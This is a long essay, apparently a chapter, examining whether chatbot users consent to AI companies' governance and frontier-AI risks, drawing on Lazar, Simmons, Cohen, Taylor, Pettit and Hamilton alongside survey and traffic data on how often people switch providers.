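The philosopher Seth Lazar applies this tradition to technology companies in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024). He writes about "algorithmic intermediaries", the computer systems through which people now deal with one another, such as social networks, search engines, messaging apps and chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The "Algorithmic City" is the network of relationships that run through them. He argues that the companies behind these systems govern people because they set, implement and enforce a community's norms. Anyone who governs has to explain what they use the power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it.

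In the section "Ease of Exit", Lazar considers the reply that none of this matters as long as users can leave, and he argues against it.

1. Staying under a regime gives its ruler authority only if the person who stays has a reasonable alternative.
2. For most people, leaving the Algorithmic City altogether costs too much to be a reasonable alternative.
3. So if staying amounts to consent, this must be because people can leave one regime for another that supports the same social relations.
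4. A choice between two awful regimes gives authority to neither, so the other regime must itself be acceptable on all three questions.
5. Therefore the appeal to exit doesn't remove the need to work out what acceptable governance would be. It assumes that somebody has already done so.

Lazar adds that the reply would let bad regimes benefit from good ones. Suppose provider B spends heavily on governing its users well, for instance by explaining its decisions and letting people appeal them, and provider A does neither. A could tell its users that they have consented to its methods because they could have gone to B. Lazar thinks it plainly unjust that A would keep its users and revenue while B paid for the fairness that supposedly justified A.

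The second step is weaker for chatbots than for the Algorithmic City as a whole. Giving up email, search, maps and messaging all at once would cut most people off from work and friends, but giving up chatbots alone would not, or not yet. Lazar expects this difference to shrink as people come to use government services through AI agents, and eventually do everything else on computers through them. The third step also requires less of a chatbot than of a social network. Someone who quits Facebook leaves friends behind, whereas someone who moves from ChatGPT to Gemini mostly leaves saved conversations and habits, though how much these matter to people is an empirical question.

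The fourth step is more controversial. Simmons would say that people can freely consent to a bad institution, just as a promise to a scoundrel is still a promise. John Rawls held instead that nobody can bind themselves to an autocratic government, even if they try. Van der Vossen points out in *Consent to Unjust Institutions* that if Rawls is right, justice limits what consent theory can establish. But Lazar may not need to settle this dispute. Simmons's example involves an actual promise, whereas a provider that appeals to tacit consent can cite only the fact that its users stayed. If they stayed because every rival was equally bad, that tells us very little about what they accept.

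Lazar probably asks too much by requiring the alternative to be acceptable in every respect. People who choose between two mediocre banks still owe the fees. A more modest requirement would be that at least one rival is free of the fault a user objects to. Staying with a provider that censors too much would then count toward consent if other providers don't, but staying with one that adds to the risk of a catastrophe would not, as long as its rivals add to it too.

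Lazar has two further objections to the appeal to exit, and neither depends on how good the alternatives are. The first is that consent loses its force when other people's choices will decide the outcome anyway. For example, a company might want to train its models on users' conversations and, once most people agree, be able to work out nearly as much about those who refuse. Anyone who expects the others to agree will lose privacy either way, so they may as well take the small benefit on offer. Their agreement shows only that they would rather lose privacy with the benefit than without it. The user in the numerical example who kept provider A while wanting a halt was in the same position. The second, similar objection concerns goods that a group can only have together, such as a healthy public debate. Individuals can't sign these away one at a time, so authority over them has to come from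 the group.

The other objection is about equality and self-government. According to the argument from exit, power is a problem only because rulers might interfere with people who can't escape. Lazar replies that a ruler who makes all the decisions and tells everyone else to accept them or leave has put himself above them, even if they can leave. They also have no share in deciding how they live together, and switching to a second ruler with the same attitude doesn't give them one. Whether this makes them unfree as a group is a further question.

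Lazar would look to resistance rather than exit for evidence of endorsement. If people can challenge those who govern them, both in elections and outside them, without great personal sacrifice, and they choose not to, that does suggest some endorsement. He also warns that easy exit can make governing harder, since effective governance needs some central authority. For example, a provider's rule against helping with malware achieves little if people who want malware can switch to a provider without the rule.

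### Terms, rules and risks

The claim that users have consented could mean that they have accepted the terms of service, agreed to live by the rules the provider sets for its models, or accepted the risks of frontier development.

The case for consent is strongest for terms of service. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts direct acts without words, like raising a hand, as express consent, and pressing a button marked "agree" is similar. But hardly anyone reads the terms, and people press the button to get help with an email, not to take on obligations. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* describes the legal philosopher's answer to the second worry. In its example, a visitor who only wants to enjoy a park enters after being told that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. On Raz's definition, it can be enough that people believe their act will change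 what others may do or demand, even if that isn't why they act. By this standard, most account holders have consented to something, if only to ordinary terms about payment and use, though people who use a model inside another company's software may not have consented even to those.

A provider's rules include which requests its models refuse, how they treat contested subjects and when the company will retire a model that people rely on. Users could consent to these rules as Hume's foreigner consents to a country's laws, if they knew what they were. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives three reasons why users often can't know. Companies keep important details secret, the systems have too many layers for one person to understand, and even experts can't explain why a trained model behaves as it does. Lazar argues that this kind of power is legitimate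 only if reasonably competent members of the community can tell that those who govern them do so properly. Publishing the rules helps with the secrecy. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and Lazar complained that an early version set Apple's terms of service beside principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and left the model to weigh them. In January 2026 the company published a new version that explains its reasons. A customer who reads it and then chooses Claude over a rival comes closer to consenting to the rules, although Anthropic alone decides what they are.

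Consent to the risks is a much larger matter. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, starts with a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. By contrast, Häggström observed just before OpenAI released GPT-5 that Sam Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people the release might endanger. No catastrophe followed, but that is only somewhat reassuring, because a jump with a 1% risk of disaster would also usually end safely.

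Under Simmons's definition, users' consent can't cover these risks, because people can only give away rights over what is theirs to control. I can perhaps let a company risk my life, but not my neighbour's. Even if every ChatGPT user had knowingly agreed to the risk, they would have accepted it only for themselves, not for nonusers.

The three objects also differ in which kind of exit is relevant to them. Staying with a provider when one could switch might show consent to that provider's terms and rules, but it can't show consent to the risks of frontier development, which are much the same after a switch. Only the choice to use frontier AI when one could abstain might show consent to those risks. The table shows whether each inference meets the five conditions from Simmons, and then those from Klosko and Lazar.

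| Condition | Staying when you could switch, as consent to a provider's rules | Using AI when you could abstain, as consent to frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| You know that your consent is at issue | Partly: you accept terms when you open an account | No: nobody asks |
| You have a period for objecting, and know how | Sometimes, when a provider announces new terms | No |
| You know when the period ends | Sometimes, for the same reason | No: development has no closing date for objections |
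| Objecting is fairly easy | Usually, though less so for a business that has built on one model | Easy for a casual user, hard where an employer expects AI |
| Objecting has no extremely harmful consequences | Usually met | Usually met for now, but some people could lose their livelihood |
| The company did not create your predicament to get your consent (Klosko) | Usually met, unless the provider deliberately makes leaving hard | Debatable where AI companies' sales to others create the pressure |
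| The alternative is acceptable (Lazar) | Only if a rival governs its users better | Varies with the person, and the risks continue |

Competition helps most with the fourth and fifth conditions, and a company could choose to meet the first three at any time. For example, OpenAI could write to every account holder, explain its plans for more powerful models and the risks, and ask anyone who objected to close their account by the end of the month. This would resemble the choice that the Laws of Athens claimed to offer. Many users would stay, and those who could comfortably have left would have given real consent on their own behalf. No developer has asked in this way, so it is difficult to say that users have already consented.

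### Whether anyone needs this much consent

A sceptic could object that this applies a theory of government to companies that merely sell things. A state can imprison and conscript people, while a company that sells chatbot subscriptions needs its customers to agree to the price but needs nobody's permission to exist. Lazar partly agrees, saying that algorithmic governance has lower stakes than state power and that losing a Google account is nothing like being sent to war. For somebody who uses a chatbot to plan meals, the sceptic is probably right that ordinary commercial consent is enough.

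The objection fails where a company's decisions affect people who aren't its customers. Lazar's 2022 paper describes COMPAS, a risk-scoring system that American courts have used to inform decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. The chief executive of the company that makes it could affect cases in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. The defendants have the most at stake, but they can't switch to another provider because the courts are the customers. A private firm may need less consent from its customers than a state needs from the people it governs, but it's hard to see why being private should entitle a firm to impose serious risks on everyone else.

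Another reply is that accepting benefits can create obligations without consent. Simmons thought this was what Locke had really discovered. The traveller on the highway hasn't agreed to anything but might still owe something, just as a person who joins a baseball game has to accept the umpire's calls. H. L. A. Hart and Rawls developed the idea into a principle of fair play. When people restrict their own freedom in a joint scheme that benefits them all, anyone who accepts the benefits has to do their part. Simmons's example is nine friends who collect old newspapers to raise money for their softball team. If one of them plays on the team but never helps collect, the others can fairly complain.

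Fair play might explain why users shouldn't abuse a free service, or why people who enjoy AI should accept some of its burdens, such as a data centre nearby, but it doesn't give the companies authority. Hart held that the obligation is owed to the other people who cooperate, so a softball player who shirks wrongs the team, not the firm that buys the newspapers. ChatGPT's users are mostly customers, not participants in a scheme of shared sacrifice. Simmons also stressed that receiving a benefit differs from accepting it. If a mad doctor kidnaps someone and injects them with a drug that makes them cleverer and stronger, they have received a benefit but haven't accepted it. Non-users who gain from AI, for instance through a cheaper medicine, have usually done nothing to seek the benefit, and those who have tried to avoid AI are in much the same position as the doctor's victim.

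Häggström accepts the most difficult reply, which is that societies impose risks without unanimous consent all the time, and have to. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse treatment. If each person could refuse a project that affects everybody, a single objector could stop it, and there would be no power stations or railways. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that anything weaker than an individual veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical model doesn't suit society-wide risks.

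Some risks are also too small to need anyone's permission. Häggström gives the example of crossing a street, which carries a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster. But the threshold for needing permission is lower than it might seem. A one-in-a-million chance that a new model kills all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though Häggström is wary of relying on such sums when the probability is tiny. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying that figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49%. Agreeing to the risk of one release would therefore not mean agreeing to the combined risk of all 35.

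Häggström's alternative to individual vetoes is collective consent through democracy. He wanted elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who understood it, and wrote in August 2025 that none of this existed. This is less demanding than Simmons's consent, because a majority can bind people who voted against it. It is still more demanding than anything a market provides, because people who don't use AI also get a vote. A difficulty Lazar raises about regulation applies here too. If a government authorises a company to exercise power, that authority comes from the government's own citizens and means little to people elsewhere. An American election could settle what Americans consent to, but about 95% of the people who would share the risk live in other countries.

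## Whether choosing among rivals frees the chooser

Marx wrote in *Wage Labour and Capital*, a set of lectures from the 1840s, that a worker can leave an employer "as often as he chooses" but can't leave the whole class of employers and stay alive, because selling labour is the worker's only source of income. He contrasted this worker with the slave, who belongs to an owner, and the serf, who belongs to the land. He concluded that the wage worker belongs to the capitalist class as a whole rather than to any particular capitalist.

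Some people feel similarly about frontier AI, since they can leave OpenAI but not the industry. Marx's reason doesn't apply here, because few people would starve without a chatbot. But his remark raises a question that the theory of consent leaves open, which is whether people who can choose among several powerful companies are free of their power. Marxists and republicans have both worked on this question, and some republicans are enthusiastic about competition.

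### Cohen's locked room

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen took seriously the objection to Marx that workers do sometimes leave the working class, for instance by opening a shop. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), he argued that each British worker was free to leave, because there were more ways out than workers trying to use them. He also argued that they couldn't all leave together, because there were far fewer ways out than workers.

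Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Whoever carries the key to the door can get out, but the door will open only once and let only one person through. Nobody picks up the key. Any of the ten could, so each is free to leave, but only because the other nine aren't using their own freedom to do so. Whatever happens, at least nine people will stay inside. Cohen called the ten collectively unfree, and he called the working class "an imprisoned class" for the same reason.

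He also explained why workers might not use the exits they have. Escape is hard, and people brought up as workers may find it difficult to become anything else. Some may not want to become employers and put others through what they went through.

Critics on the right disliked the second claim. They could say that collective unfreedom is everywhere and usually harmless. Any qualified student is free to apply to Harvard, though Harvard can't take them all. Cohen replied that whether collective unfreedom is harmful depends on what people are missing. The disappointed student can go to Yale, but the worker who can't get out has to keep taking orders to earn a living.

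Critics on the left disliked the first claim. The philosopher George Brenkert challenged Cohen's inference from spare exits to each worker's freedom, and Cohen (1985), in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, restated and defended the argument. The dispute depends largely on what makes an exit open. A worker might lack the skills to run a business, or might reasonably fear ending up worse off if it failed. In the original article, Cohen had separated being free to do something from being able to do it. He was free to swim the English Channel but unable to, while the world's best swimmer, if jailed, would be able to swim it but not free to. He made an exception for prisoners whose jailer starves them until none can lift the key, since their weakness does make them unfree. He also thought that people differ in how much risk they find acceptable, and that immigrants, who often start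 from a worse position, may have more reason to take the risk.

Even if Cohen was right about this, a defender of the AI companies can't use his result to show that users consent. Consent requires a reasonable alternative, and leaving isn't one if it risks ruin, even for someone who is free to leave.

### How AI differs from the room

Switching between AI providers is not much like leaving Cohen's room, because one user's move from ChatGPT to Gemini doesn't stop anyone else from switching. Gemini's servers would probably fail if all of ChatGPT's users arrived on the same afternoon, but the philosopher John Gray answered that sort of worry by pointing out that telephone subscribers can't all make calls at once either, and nobody thinks this makes them unfree.

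Each person who abstains from AI probably makes it a little easier for others to abstain, whereas one person's departure from the room traps the other nine. A programmer who refuses AI tools, for example, loses less if half the team refuses them too. If nobody else used AI, the loss from abstaining in the earlier numerical example might fall from 20 to nearly nothing.

The common harms reverse the example more completely. One person can leave the room but ten can't, whereas a collective halt might do for everyone what no user can do alone. Cohen's theory also covers this case, since he distinguished what each member of a class can do from what the class can do as a group. He pointed out that the working class might be free to overthrow capitalism even though no single worker is. People who object to the risks of frontier AI are in a similar position, and they need a way to act together more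 than another way to leave individually.

Still, the room resembles the AI market in one respect. Like the observer in the numerical example, a visitor who saw ten people sitting quietly beside an unused key couldn't tell whether they liked the room. They might be staying partly out of concern for one another.

Schmidt (2020), in *Does collective unfreedom matter?*, thinks we can explain what is wrong in the room without appealing to collective freedom. On his account, each prisoner is individually unfree because any of the other nine could walk out at any moment and lock the rest in for good, even if none of them intends to. Those left behind couldn't reverse the departure or punish it. A prisoner's only defence is to leave first, trapping the other nine.

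Schmidt doesn't think such a defence counts for much. He imagines that Joe keeps humiliating Maria in public and she could stop him only by shooting him, which she would get away with. It would be absurd to say that she implicitly consents to the bullying by not shooting him. The same goes for some ways of avoiding AI. Suppose a nurse could escape a hospital's AI system only by resigning and leaving a ward dangerously short of staff. If the nurse stayed, we could infer concern for the patients but very little about the nurse's opinion of the system.

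### The republican case for competition

Schmidt's solution relies on the republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are free when nobody has unchecked power over them. Its proponents often give the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do whatever they like, but only because the master allows it, and he could change his mind. Its proponents call this domination. Philip Pettit, the theory's most influential modern proponent, wrote that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other could make.

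An AI provider can change what its model will discuss, raise the price, or withdraw a model that people depend on. Republican political theorists hold that a person who has a master is unfree even if the master is kind. On the face of it, then, they should be hostile to AI companies however well the companies behave.

Competition may change this. Adam Smith observed that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers doesn't depend entirely on any one of them. Pettit made a similar point about employment in "Freedom in the Market" (2006), arguing that in a well-functioning labour market a badly treated worker could move to another employer, so nobody would depend on a particular master. Taylor went further in *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), arguing that republicans should celebrate competitive markets for the same reason they value the rule of law. Taylor's later book, *Exit Left*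 (2017), extended the case for exit to marriages and local governments.

Taylor begins with Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company was for a long time almost the only employer. Such a company can pay people less than their work brings in, favour some over others, and deny them breaks or safe conditions, because they have nowhere else to work. Taylor then supposes that there are many employers and that workers can move between them without losing anything. An employer that underpays will lose its staff to rivals, so their offers determine what it has to pay and it can no longer set wages at will. It also can't mistreat people with impunity, because they will leave and its profits will fall. The second part of Pettit's definition is then no longer met, without anyone having to vote, organise or complain.

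Bosses would still give orders, but Taylor gives an example to show why this needn't be domination. A diner who orders *omakase* at a sushi restaurant lets the chef decide what to serve. The chef doesn't dominate the diner, who expects to enjoy the meal, could have eaten at another restaurant or at home, and can rely on the chef to stay within certain limits, such as serving only Japanese food. Chatbot users also leave many decisions to someone else, such as how cautious the model should be about medical questions. I expect Taylor's answer is roughly right for a casual user. OpenAI knows that someone who finds ChatGPT too preachy can try Gemini the same evening.

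The political theorist Mark Warren gave a democratic argument for exit in "Voting with Your Feet" (2011). Complaining effectively takes education, organisation and spare time, so people who lack these mostly stay silent. Leaving takes much less, and leaders have a reason to listen to people who might leave. Warren therefore wanted governments to make exit available to everyone, not only the rich, for instance by giving parents school vouchers. The argument has some force for AI, since many people who would never write to OpenAI or attend a public hearing can delete an app.

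But deleting an app puts little pressure on a company if, as in Hirschman's three-firm example, new customers replace the ones who leave. A moderate amount of choice could even be worse than none, because people with a tolerable alternative are less likely to organise, while the rivals may be too few or too similar to restrain one another. Warren's argument works best when leaving is easy and the alternatives are good, so it doesn't follow that every small increase in choice gives people more power.

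### What the market would have to be like

Taylor wants the state to create the conditions for competition, since he doesn't think markets become competitive by themselves. A market of a few frontier developers could meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

In Taylor's ideal market, there are so many buyers and sellers that none of them can influence the price. Frontier AI is far from this, since two companies handle most of Americans' prompts. But potential rivals count too, and open-weight models may provide some, at least for tasks that don't need the best model. Sellers must also be independent of one another. Taylor gives the example of nursing. Even a large city may have only a few hospitals, and these often agree on nurses' pay, or follow one another's lead without any agreement, under the name of "wage standardization". Frontier developers could likewise end up with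 the same rules without conspiring, because they face many of the same lawsuits and political pressures. How much their models actually differ is an empirical question.

Exit must also be cheap, which it usually is for individuals but not for businesses that have built on one model.

Information is a more promising case for government action. Taylor notes that workers may stay in bad jobs because they don't know about better ones, and suggests that state agencies collect and publish the information workers need. A regulator could similarly make AI developers disclose how they test their models and what they do with users' conversations. That would help users who want to choose the more careful company, if one is in fact more careful.

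The most easily forgotten condition is that people should be able to leave the market entirely. For workers, Taylor and several other republicans favour an unconditional basic income, paid to everyone whether or not they have a job. Pettit called the ability to fall back on one the most effective protection of all. The diner in the sushi restaurant could have eaten at home. For AI, the equivalent would be the ability to abstain without serious loss, which might mean a right to deal with a human official, or protection for employees who do their work well without AI. Governments could provide these safeguards, but competing AI companies have no particular reason to.

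Taylor also relies heavily on antitrust law, where customers' interests may conflict with the case for a halt. Breaking up the largest companies would give users more providers to choose from, but it would also increase the number of developers who had to stop before anyone could safely stop. A private agreement among them to stop might also look like the collusion that antitrust law exists to prevent. A law that bound every developer would avoid the collusion problem, but there would still be more developers to stop.

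Even if the market met all these conditions, Taylor's argument would cover only buyers and sellers, because it concerns freedom from domination in economic exchange. He adds that perfect competition serves everyone's interests "under certain conditions", and one of the conditions in standard economics is that trade does no uncompensated harm to outsiders. The common harms of frontier AI violate that condition. A thousand frontier developers would have to please their customers, but they would have no more reason than five to avoid harming people who live beside a data centre.

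Some republicans might answer that a common harm, however bad, isn't domination. Pettit defines interference as a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, and Taylor points out that people who live on a coast aren't dominated just because a hurricane might hit them. No developer that raises the risk of a catastrophe is trying to worsen anyone's choices. I think this takes the definition too literally. Unlike a hurricane, a company's leaders can decide how much risk to impose on other people, and may know roughly what they are doing. If they needn't answer to the people at risk, they are much like the kindly master, even though the harm is a side effect.

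### "They can leave"

Michael Walzer objected that members' freedom to leave an organisation, however easy leaving may be, is a poor reason to deny them a share in its decisions. Western democracies place strict controls on their governments, but their companies, universities and churches mostly escape such controls, usually on the excuse that unhappy members can leave. Hirschman, who discussed Walzer's objection, added that organisations seem to find it easier to put off internal democracy when their members have more opportunities to leave.

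In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer used the example of Pullman, Illinois, a town near Chicago that the railway carriage maker George Pullman built for his workers in the 1880s. Pullman owned the houses, shops and public buildings, and ran the town without an elected government. People had moved there willingly and could leave, but Walzer argued that owning the town didn't entitle Pullman to govern them.

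Most chatbot users are more like a restaurant's customers than Pullman's tenants, and it would be odd to say that every customer should have a vote on the menu. Walzer's objection is stronger where people have to live under terms a company sets, as may be true of employees who must use its model or a profession that has reorganised itself around AI. Lazar similarly objects to rulers who tell people to accept their decisions or leave.

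Robin (2012), in *Libertarianism's Cold, Cold Heart*, imagines a more extreme case, in which Canada is a dictatorship and the United States promises a free ticket and a job to every Canadian who wants to leave. Robin says those who stayed would not be free, because exit limits how far coercion reaches without reducing it for the people who remain. Taylor could reply that a dictator whose subjects can leave so easily will soon have to treat them better or rule an empty country. Either could be right, depending on how much the dictator needs the subjects. A dictator who lives on oil revenue can let them go. A frontier developer needs customers, but not any particular ones, so exit best protects the users who stay when many others would leave over the same fault.

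Republicans disagree about how far to rely on exit. *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control* identifies two responses to the power of managers and places Pettit among those who favour free markets backed by an effective right to leave. Nien-hê Hsieh argues instead that workers need to be able to contest decisions without quitting. Taylor replies that a union or regulator strong enough to restrain employers may start to dominate people itself, so he would keep voice for cases where competition can't restrain employers.

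Taylor concedes that if the state couldn't have brought competition to Butte, unions and job protections might have been the town's best defence against Anaconda. The common harms of AI seem to be a similar case, because no policy can give people a rival provider whose customers are exempt from the risk of a catastrophe. By Taylor's reasoning, people therefore need some form of voice over these harms, whatever competition does for the price and quality of chatbots. His warning still applies, since an agency with the power to halt AI development everywhere would need strong checks on what else it did with that power.

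### Why leaving may not end the domination

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that individuals can't escape this sort of power by their own actions. Most of the paper is about advertising and social media algorithms. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he is adjusting his behaviour to a system he can't control, much as a slave might flatter a master to stay out of trouble.

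Hamilton gives two reasons why people can't solve the problem by deleting their accounts. First, Google gathers data through email and online documents, so anyone who wanted to avoid advertisements based on that data would have to give up most of the internet, even at work. Second, social media influences how other people think and vote, so someone who has left every platform will still live under the politicians those people elect and the laws those politicians pass.

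The first reason is weaker for chatbots, as is Lazar's point about what people lose by leaving, but the second applies just as well. If a widely used model nudged its users towards one party, people who don't use AI would still live under the government those users helped elect.

Hamilton doesn't need to show that this has happened. Hamilton acknowledges research that eases some of the fears about social media algorithms, but argues that the power to influence people is enough for domination, whether or not anyone uses it. This makes the charge rather easy to prove. Hamilton accepts that it might also apply to *The New York Times* and Fox News, and we can't judge how much to worry about OpenAI from a theory that covers all of them. Schmidt's version is more helpful here because it treats domination as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how many choices are exposed and how important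 they are, how effectively the powerful party could interfere, and how well others can control it. A company whose model has a billion weekly users ranks high on the first factor, but how effectively it could interfere is much less certain.

In one of Hamilton's cases, Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and OpenAI blocked his access to end the campaign. Many people would think this decision sensible, but a private company made it without any involvement from voters. Competition could have weakened OpenAI's power over Miller, because he could have taken the idea to a rival or to an open-weight model, but it would not have given the town any say in whether chatbots may run for office. If anything, easier switching would have made Miller harder to stop without passing a law.

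Hamilton doesn't want to prevent AI development, and sees some value in markets. Customers like having control over their data, which gives companies a commercial reason to offer it, as Apple did when it let people tell apps not to track them. But Hamilton thinks political institutions matter more, and that they have to cross borders because the companies do. The paper's model is the European Union, whose digital laws restrict how large technology companies gather data and require them to do more to police content. Those laws have force largely because the companies want to do business in Europe. They would give Europeans much less control over a developer willing to stay out of the European market and train its models elsewhere.

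## How easily users move between providers

The republican case for competition works only if leaving a provider is easy. Surveys, diaries and traffic records give a rough idea of how many people and firms switch providers and what stops the others from switching.

### People who use several chatbots

*Beyond Benchmarks*, published in March 2026, compares the users of seven chatbots. Its authors recruited people in late 2025 through professional networks and through Reddit forums about AI and productivity. They received 388 responses in two waves and based their comparisons on the 237 people in the second. The table shows the share of those 237 who had used each chatbot in the previous six months, and the number who said they had made it their main chatbot after switching from another.

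| Chatbot | Had used it | Had switched to it | Of these, came from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67% | 12 | – |
| Gemini | 48% | 21 | 18 |
| Claude | 25% | 14 | 11 |
| Grok | 15% | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral | 13% | 8 | 6 |

About a quarter had also used the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, and half of those who had switched to it came from ChatGPT.

Among the 170 people who gave complete answers, 82% used at least two chatbots and 53% used at least three. Of the 49 people who had switched to one of the four rivals in the table, 40 had left ChatGPT. This is partly because most people start there: 72% of ChatGPT's users said it was their first chatbot. Still, only 12 people had switched from a rival to ChatGPT. In Hirschman's example of three firms with the same fault, arrivals cancel out departures. Here, ChatGPT lost more people to rivals than it gained from them, so OpenAI could have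 learned something from the people who left, if it noticed them while its total number of users kept growing.

The paper concludes that switching costs are negligible, since a user can open another browser tab. But this shows how easy it is to add a provider, not how easy it is to leave one. A hypothetical question in the same survey comes closer to measuring the difficulty of leaving. The survey asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%, which would be $5 a month on a $20 subscription. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor, and 14.5%, or ten people, would stop using AI tools entirely. Anyone who would give up AI over $5 a month can presumably do without it and not lose much, so those ten seem to have the reasonable alternative that consent theory requires. Ten is a small number, though, and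 people don't always do what they tell a survey they would.

The sample also consists largely of enthusiasts. Four in five used a chatbot daily, and software developers were the largest occupational group. Casual users probably use fewer chatbots and may not know the rivals well. Habit seems to matter even among the enthusiasts. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. The authors think a first chatbot sets people's expectations. It could also be that people who try several are harder to please.

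Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, studied how people combine chatbots day to day. Ten people aged 23 to 29 recorded each use of a model in a diary for four days, and the researchers then interviewed them about the 129 entries. All ten had a main model and turned to others for particular jobs. Four used the same main model for everything, three kept theirs for work, and three had one for work and another for private life. One participant pasted Claude's answers into ChatGPT and asked it to assess them. Another would switch as soon as a new model scored higher on a programming test.

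The study recruited only people who already used at least two services, so it can't show how common that is. Four of the ten participants sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining themselves to a new one seemed more trouble than any better answers would be worth. One of them, a wildlife photographer, said that Gemini already knew all about their passion for birds, and that they could have spent a day "taming Claude" to the same point but found the idea too annoying. Adding a second chatbot therefore seems easier than replacing the first.

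### Traffic and business surveys

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection, is probably the easiest place to switch. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter earns its money from customers who want several models, so it has an interest in the paper's conclusion that using many models is the future.

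The study found that no provider dominated and that open-weight models had grown to about a third of the traffic. Most people who tried a given model soon stopped using it. Among the most loyal groups, those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, about 40% were still active five months later. The study compares this to Cinderella's slipper, arguing that the first model to solve a customer's problem keeps that customer, who then builds systems around it and has less and less reason to move. However, retention was counted separately for each model, so a customer who switched from one Claude model to a newer one could count as a loss for the older model. The figures therefore exaggerate how many customers left a company.

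They also found that a model priced 10% lower was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, and concluded that demand doesn't respond much to price. Their estimate compares models of very different quality, so it doesn't show what customers do when their own provider raises its prices. Some of them do leave. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the example of Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

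Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, also estimated more recent OpenRouter traffic. The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of it in one week of January 2026 and 23% in a week of July. Yet their traffic nearly tripled, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens, because the total grew almost eightfold. Despite the lost share, managers at the four companies may not have seen the fall in use that, in Hirschman's account, prompts managers to look for a fault.

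Large businesses seem to switch much less often. According to a widely repeated figure, only 11% of enterprise teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. Costa (2026) repeats the figure in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* and credits Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveyed 150 technical leaders in July 2025 and about 500 American business decision-makers that November. Costa points out that Menlo invests in Anthropic. In Menlo's surveys, Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. If customers rarely leave, Anthropic's new customers are worth more, so the 11% figure is convenient for Menlo. That isn't a reason to dismiss it, but it would be more convincing from a source with no stake in it.

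Some support comes from Andreessen Horowitz, even though it has invested in OpenAI. The firm surveyed 100 executives of very large companies in January 2026, and Costa reports that 81% of their companies were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% the year before. Companies therefore seem to add providers without dropping the ones they have, which would explain how OpenAI's share could fall so far when hardly anyone left. The 11% understates the pressure on providers, because a company that is unhappy with OpenAI can keep its contract and give its next project to Anthropic.

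Costa argues that companies use several providers because the models are good at different things. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, originally used only OpenAI's models. It then found in tests on legal work that Google's Gemini was best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 was best at pre-trial analysis, and it now sends tasks to three providers. Using several providers can also protect customers against losing access to one. In August 2025 the US government licensed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for federal agencies within 15 days, for a dollar or less per agency. When the government banned Anthropic, which makes Claude, from federal contracts six months later, an agency that had taken all three would still have had the other two.

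Switching is feasible for many individuals, as the uninstalls during the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT also suggest. Leaving is therefore a fairly easy way for them to object to a provider, which meets the fourth of Simmons's five conditions for tacit consent. But staying does not by itself show consent. The 89% of teams that didn't change provider presumably include some that were satisfied, some that found moving too expensive and some that never considered it. A survey could separate these groups. Even the satisfied teams would have shown only that they prefer their provider to its rivals, and no one had told any of the teams that staying would count as agreement to something larger.

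### What holds people back

The photographer's difficulty with Claude is the most familiar obstacle to switching. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations needs less explanation, and Taboga puts this accumulated history first among the obstacles that protect the big American companies. This obstacle has also been the easiest to reduce. ChatGPT users can download their conversations. Anthropic offers a prompt that people can paste into their old chatbot to make it list what it remembers about them, and they then paste the list into Claude. The photographer could probably have used this to tell Claude about the birds in a few minutes. The method works less well in the middle of a complicated job. Pyo and colleagues found that people who changed models partway through had to restate their goals and constraints from scratch, and suggested a portable "task card" to carry these between different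 companies' models.

European law helps people move their data between providers, though it cannot make a new model behave like the old one. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in a machine-readable form, and have the company send it directly to a rival where this is technically feasible. Regulators' guidance excludes conclusions the company has drawn from the data, so the right covers what people typed but may not cover a chatbot's inferences about their character. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud services, whose customers are mostly businesses. It requires providers to let customers leave on no more than two months' notice and to help them move their data.

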